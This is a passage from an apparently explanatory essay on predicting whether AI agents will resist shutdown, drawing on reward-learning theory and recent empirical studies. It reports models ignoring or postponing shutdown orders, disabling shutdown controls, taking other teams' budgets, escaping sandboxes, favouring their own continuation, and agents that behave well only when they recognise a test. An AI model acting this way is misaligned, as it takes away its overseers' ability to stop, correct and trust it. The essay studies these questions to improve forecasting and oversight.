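After five choices, both observers consider A very unlikely (0.8% and 2.3%), but they disagree about shutdown far more than they did at the start. Another 495 choices hardly reduce the disagreement, because B and C predict the same choices between rooms, so observing those choices can't change the odds between them. Those odds were even for the first observer and 3 to 1 for the second, a difference that had less effect on their predictions about shutdown while A had much of the probability.

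When shutdown is unlocked, the agent would choose it with probability 76% under B but only 5% under A or C, so observing a single choice of shutdown multiplies the odds of B by 16.

These figures depend on α. If the observers thought that the agent picked the better room only 60% of the time, the five choices would favour B and C over A by a factor of about 3, not 64, and the first observer would still give A 13%. If they thought it did so 99% of the time, the factor would be about 970,000. (The choices are themselves evidence about α, because such a reliable agent would seldom pick the worse room once in five visits.)

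### What unlimited data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determine what remains unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data. They model a data source as a function *f* that maps a reward function to observations. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the data can narrow it down only to a set of reward functions.

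The remaining ambiguity may be harmless. If every reward function in the set leads to the same choice in the situation we care about, we can forecast that choice without knowing which function is right. For example, we can never detect potential-based shaping from a policy, but shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. They showed that, for agents that make mistakes in one standard way, shaping is essentially the only part of the reward function that we can't determine from a fully known policy.

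An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, which shows us only which option is best. An agent that follows the formula above also picks worse options, at rates that depend on how much worse they are, so we can infer from a four-to-one split between two rooms that their values differ by 1. This inference works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula and we know α. Skalse and colleagues point out that such assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

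The rewards of states that an optimal agent never visits are much harder to narrow down. They can be almost anything, as long as they aren't so high that the agent should have gone there. This restriction caused problems for Krakovna and Kramar's proof.

Even a state the agent knows well can become unpredictable if the environment changes. Suppose a worn off-switch shuts the agent down half the time and otherwise sends it to room 1. The agent's reward for each step depends on where the step leads, so its behaviour shows only the average reward for pressing the switch. An average of 0.5 fits rewards of 1 for shutdown and 0 for the room, but it also fits 0 and 1, or −99 and 100. If an engineer repairs the switch so that it always shuts the agent down, the reward for pressing it could be 1, 0 or −99. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's effects have changed, any expected reward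 for that action is compatible with some reward function that fits the old data perfectly. Their result relies on letting rewards depend on where a step leads.

### Preferences or mistakes?

So far we have assumed that we know how the agent turns a reward function into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper is about people, whose planning is full of systematic errors, but its argument applies to any agent. It describes an agent by a pair (*p*, *R*), where the planner *p* is a rule that turns a reward function *R* into a policy. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy π can look for pairs with *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because *p* could return π for every reward function.

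Results of this kind often go away if we favour simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann try a simplicity prior over pairs. Any pair that fits contains enough information to write out π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum, since it takes only a few extra instructions to build them from π:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
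- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negatives of those rewards.

Every sensible pair also has a mirror image. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function the way *p* treats its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

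and the mirror image needs only two extra minus signs. A simplicity prior therefore gives similar weight to an agent that likes shutdown and pursues it sensibly and to one that hates shutdown and plans as badly as it can. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help if the two pairs behave identically in all of them.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the three strange ones, because human judgements about what counts as a mistake involve so many arbitrary details.

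The mirror image is less of a problem for someone who only wants to forecast whether an agent will shut down, because either pair gives the same forecast. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to find out what people value, and for that purpose the difference matters, because a machine that inferred −*R* instead of *R* would work against the person it was supposed to help.

The difficulty arises again when an agent's planner changes but its goal doesn't. An agent that has always shut down when asked may want to comply, or it may want to stay on but plan too poorly to find a way. If developers then improve its planning, it will keep complying in the first case but may stop in the second.

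### Observations that help more

Observing an agent in new environments is the natural way to fill gaps in what its behaviour reveals about rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something that the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several.

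An observer who can choose the environments learns much faster. The two-goal agent from earlier ignores an order if its weight on progress, *w*, is above 1/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the progress at stake. If we keep giving it orders with *g* at 1 and it keeps obeying, we learn only that *w* is at most 1/2. If we instead choose *g* each time so that the threshold falls in the middle of the remaining range, every response halves the range, and ten orders locate *w* to within 0.001. By then it hardly matters whether our prior was uniform over *w* or over *w*². This only works for weights that the orders involve, though.

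Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we also need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the rewards, which we can't get from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, but developers can do a little better with an AI system because they can test what it is able to do separately from what it tends to do. For instance, they could instruct the agent to keep itself running in a sealed environment. If it succeeds, and still shuts down on request in similar environments, inability no longer explains its compliance. If it fails, they learn less, since it might have failed on purpose.

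### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a separate reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In the studies described here, the researchers chose the reward models, so they could compare the recovered reward with the real one.

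Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models to write less toxic text. For each model, they then looked for a reward function that scored its output after this training higher than its output before. On 500 test sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from harmless text with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model.

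For the smaller model, 60 rounds of fitting produced 60 reward models. Eight of these performed similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones, so the reward was only partially identifiable. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, because practitioners can pick the version that suits them. That makes sense if the goal is to train another model, but anyone trying to learn what this model pursues still has eight candidate answers.

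Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a distribution over reward functions instead. They make the reward a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal states, with a normal prior centred on zero for each weight. They then update in five rounds on pairs of outputs from before and after RLHF, using the result of each round as the prior for the next. On the toxicity task, the average reward function in the final distribution gave the right output the higher reward in 75% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion.

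When the team retrained the original billion-parameter model using the reward from the first of the five rounds, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retraining with rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

Bou and colleagues found that the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which measures its volume, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. They take this as evidence that the reward had become much more identifiable, but accuracy barely changed (76% with one round and 75% with five). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrives in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same data, the extra narrowing came from their approximation and not from evidence. They also acknowledge that their method assumes the true objective is a weighted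 sum of these features, and the distribution can be narrow even if that assumption is false.

Their method is more convincing as a way for an observer to tell when not to trust the inferred reward, since the distribution's spread can grow on unfamiliar inputs. When they planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the spread identified the affected outputs fairly well, scoring up to 0.88 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

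The largest differences between recovered and true rewards may lie outside anything these comparisons can detect. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR^3*, worked with Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. They trained a network to pick out the one answer that came from the model after RLHF from a set in which the others came from the model before it. In theory, this recovers

R(x, y) = β·log[ P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

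where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and β reflects how strongly RLHF held the model close to its starting point. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. Models retrained on them were also hard to tell from the originals, and won 46% to 49% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4.

Because the formula uses a ratio, anything the two models have in common cancels out. If the model already tended to resist shutdown before RLHF, and RLHF didn't change this, the recovered reward would not reflect it. This suits the aim of Beigi and colleagues, which was to explain what RLHF changed, but a forecast about shutdown also needs to cover what RLHF left alone.

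These studies also tested the recovered rewards mostly on the same kinds of text used to recover them. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends finding all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour and using them to bound the probability of harmful actions under new conditions. This is still a proposal for language models, but it is the same approach as keeping several priors and reporting the range.

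### An agent that recognises tests

Behaviour can narrow the distribution only if the candidates predict different behaviour. Some agents might behave well only when they believe that someone is testing them. Suppose developers consider three possibilities before a shutdown test:

- The agent obeys shutdown orders everywhere (70%).
- It obeys them only when it recognises a test (20%).
- It always resists them (10%).

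Suppose also that the second kind of agent recognises every test. If the agent passes, the developers can rule out the third possibility. The probability that it obeys everywhere rises to 78%, but the probability that it obeys only in tests rises too, to 22%. The odds between these two are 3.5 to 1, as they were before, because both agents were certain to pass. In general,

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | obeys everywhere) / P(pass | obeys only in tests)

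and when this last ratio, the likelihood ratio, is 1, a million passes have no more effect than none. If the two kinds of agent are the only possibilities left, good test behaviour leaves the prior exactly as it was.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this. An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested. Two hypotheses about an agent are indistinguishable under a set of tests if they give every possible result the same probability. The agent need not intend to deceive, since a model that has merely overfitted to the style of test questions would produce the same results. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to behave differently when it saw explicit signs of evaluation, which shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model but not that they tend to.

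Real agents may not recognise every test. If the agent that obeys only in tests recognises one with probability *q* and resists otherwise, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/*q*. With *q* at 95%, one pass raises the odds against the agent being of this kind only from 3.5 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. A hundred passes are much stronger evidence if the tests are varied enough that the agent's failures to recognise them are independent. The ratio is then (1/0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 169, and the probability that the agent obeys only in tests falls to about 0.2%. If the tests instead share a style that the agent either recognises or doesn't, they count as one test, and the probability stays at about 21%.

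A failed test is still strong evidence against an agent, since an agent that obeys everywhere would not have failed. The same tests can therefore be very useful for finding bad agents even when passing them is almost no evidence that an agent is good.

Santos-Grueiro argues that behavioural tests alone can't solve this problem and that observers need other information, such as signals from inside the model. Lowering *q* would also help, for example by building tests from records of real use. Developers could also watch how the agent behaves in real use, where the two kinds of agent act differently. But if the difference is a serious attempt to resist shutdown, developers might first observe it when it causes a disaster.

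## What do populations of trained agents show?

When an agent's own behaviour isn't enough to predict what it will do, an observer could use the record of agents that developers have already trained, much as insurers set a new driver's premium from the accident records of similar drivers. If 40 of 1,000 earlier agents resisted shutdown, the observer could start with a 4% chance that the new agent will resist, and wouldn't need a measure over goals.

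The reference class problem applies here too, so the record of earlier agents is useful only if it meets three conditions. The agents must have had similar training, because a different reward or dataset can produce a different objective. Their training runs must be independent, since a thousand copies of one network count as one case. All the agents must also take the same test.

Suppose a developer trains 50 agents from separate random starts and all of them accept shutdown. If 6% of such runs produced an agent that resists, the chance that all 50 would accept is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true share is below 6%. Testing one agent 50 times would not support this conclusion, because the next training run might produce a different agent.

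### One training set-up, many seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. When researchers repeat training and change only the seed, they sample from the distribution of agents that the training method defines.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each run started from the same pre-trained network, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer differed. On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on about 93% of the answers.

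In the second test, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences that checked whether the models knew that a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. However, results were fairly consistent in five of that test's six main categories. Repeated runs therefore support good forecasts of some behaviours and very poor forecasts of others, and the ordinary test scores did not show which behaviours could be forecast well.

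D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, they found that equally good models differing only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, behaved differently on tests of unusual inputs. If failures on these tests came only from a mismatch between the training data and the real world, these models should all fail in the same way.

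Results for newer language models are mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that training mostly went the same way across seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the word predictions of models with different seeds move apart during training, and that only those of larger models later come back together. This is some reason to expect large models to depend less on the seed, though models that agree closely on the average word could still disagree about a rare decision.

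Further training can bring the differences back. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two versions of a model that were both 60% accurate but gave the same answer only 20% of the time, the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each set-up. Further training made the models more harmful in every set-up, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

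The most relevant study for forecasts about goals is Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They trained 12 open models to write insecure code, with two seeds each, and then had them complete sentences unrelated to code, on subjects including power and self-preservation. For comparison, they trained copies on secure code. Two of the 12 models gave significantly more misaligned answers than their secure-code copies on both seeds, and three did so on only one seed.

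In all three of those cases it was the second seed. A study that used only the first seed would have found the problem in two models, and a study that used only the second would have found it in five. (The difference is partly a matter of where the cutoff for significance falls, since the three models leaned the same way on the first seed.)

The length of training mattered too. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no significant misalignment after 8 of its 40 training steps, though it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Two agents trained on the same data and with nearly the same skill can therefore belong in different classes because one trained for longer.

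### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to the coin. When they moved the coin from its usual place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles as well as before, so it had kept its skill but applied it to the wrong goal. The behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

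The coin did influence the agent somewhat. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the real agent missed it less often.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment but varied how widely the coin could be placed. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

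Variety doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also ran the maze experiment with the mouse and the cheese, and gradually enlarged the area in the top-right corner where the cheese could be. The mouse kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

A prior that treats the coin and the end of the level alike gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the agent's goal, but the actual agents mostly went to the end, regardless of the seed. They resemble the earlier example of a training method that produces the same objective every time, whereas the BERT models' answers about doctors and lawyers look more like separate draws. We can't tell from the set of compatible goals which pattern to expect.

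The frequency also applies only to a particular training set-up, not to CoinRun agents in general, because moving just a few coins changed it.

It is safer to record how often agents do something than how often they have a particular goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated how well it was doing. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got there. We would therefore infer a different goal from the critic's estimates than from the agent's actions.

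### Shutdown requests to language models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took records of agents partway through computing tasks and inserted one of six messages telling the agent to stop. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its trusted operator. Seven models took 63,000 of these tests in all. The table shows how often each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs where the agents could not check who sent the message.

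| Model | Fixing software bugs | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions | Command-line tasks, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

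An agent that ignores an unsigned message may only be guarding against an attack. To check this, Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown message in files that the agents read while working. The right response was to carry on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen never stopped, so its 47.5% probably reflects suspicion as well as reluctance to stop.

Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, though. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it valid. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the agent's stated reason was that the task came first, although that may not be the real cause.

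The wording of the request also affected whether agents complied. They were most likely to comply when they were told that someone had cancelled the task. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, in one case it treated this as a reason to hurry and finish.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested a wider range of behaviour. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling shutdown controls or taking credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models did so in about 17% of their runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, and none of the others exceeded 6.5%.

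Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

In two versions of each task, the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. This supports one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents do some things because they are useful. It doesn't support the thesis's claim about a wide range of goals, because researchers had assigned all the models' tasks.

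Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst models in this study, but it defied at most 1.1% of the shutdown requests that it could check. A frequency from one test may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's results on another, even when both tests concern closely related behaviour.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as its replacement, with the same performance figures both times. The researchers counted how often a model favored keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

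A model that answered at random would do this 25% of the time, but it would argue against its own side just as often, and the models hardly ever did that. A simpler explanation than self-preservation is that the models argued for whichever side the prompt assigned to them, as a debater would. Tests in which a model is ordered to stop are probably better evidence of whether it will obey such an order.

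These rates also depended heavily on how developers trained and configured the models. Two versions of Qwen3-30B with the same base model but different further training scored 76.6% and 33.2%. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when it reasoned for longer. GPT-5.1-Chat scored 20.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, scored 61.3%.

### Comparing the tests with the count of goals

By Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, an agent with three suitable alternatives to shutdown avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 3/4. In Biyani and colleagues' three sets of tests, agents failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time when they could check the signature.

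The low rates are strong evidence against using 3/4 as a forecast for similar models in similar situations. They don't refute the theorem, because the tests don't meet its assumptions. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a request to stop is related to some of what the models met in training. The agents' tasks also came from the prompt, not from a random draw.

If each model's goal were a separate draw from one prior, we would expect about three quarters of the models to avoid shutdown nearly every time and the rest to accept it. Differences between models therefore don't rule out such a prior on their own. But most of the rates of shutdown avoidance are low but not zero, which counts against it. The rates also change with things an observer can find out, such as the model's further training, the wording of the request and whether the agent can check who sent it, so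 an observer who knows these things has no reason to treat the models as interchangeable.

A single average rate does even worse. If every run in *Instrumental Choices* had the same 5.1% chance of a shortcut, each model would have taken about 9 shortcuts in its 168 runs, give or take 3. The two Gemini models took 29 and 28, and two other models took none. Runs of the same task aren't fully independent, so the true margin is wider than 3. Even after allowing for this, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the gap between the Gemini models and the rest at between 3 and 28 percentage points.

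Successive models from one developer can also differ. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new Mythos 5.2 model escaped less often from sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

These tests show how a forecast based on earlier models can go out of date, although they weren't about shutdown. Someone who expected Mythos 5.2 to escape as often as its predecessors would have overestimated the rate. Developers also try to fix the faults that such tests reveal, so publishing a high rate may itself change the next model.

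### Few developers and shared text

Ten models provide less evidence than ten independent cases. If the results for any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average over *n* models is only as informative as the average over

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven models are worth 1.75 independent cases, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

Nobody has measured this correlation for shutdown, but there are good reasons to think it is positive. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they use similar methods and much of the same text. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that further training makes a model settle on a few favourite answers when asked for something random, such as a number. One model family's favourites predicted those of another family that different developers had trained separately.

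Agents with different names are not always separate cases. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

More seeds would help separate luck from the effects of training, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because each run is expensive. The shutdown tests generally cover one version of each model, so we can't tell whether retraining Qwen would produce 11.7% again.

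Future systems may also fall outside the class. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. But he denies that this is good evidence of what models would do if their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because the tests cover few tasks and involve no serious harm. He adds that unclear instructions can cause apparent resistance. He reports that researchers at Google DeepMind removed it in one widely discussed test by explaining to the models how to let the shutdown happen.

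Thorstad's objection applies equally to reassuring results. A low rate of resistance on programming tasks is weak evidence about a more capable system with much more to gain by staying on. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and that agents might resist more strongly when pursuing goals acquired in training. Their tests would give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the shutdown request.

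Capability can change the frequencies too. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the only open models that became misaligned on both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. Researchers who tested only smaller open models would have found none that were consistently misaligned, and would have had little warning about the larger ones.
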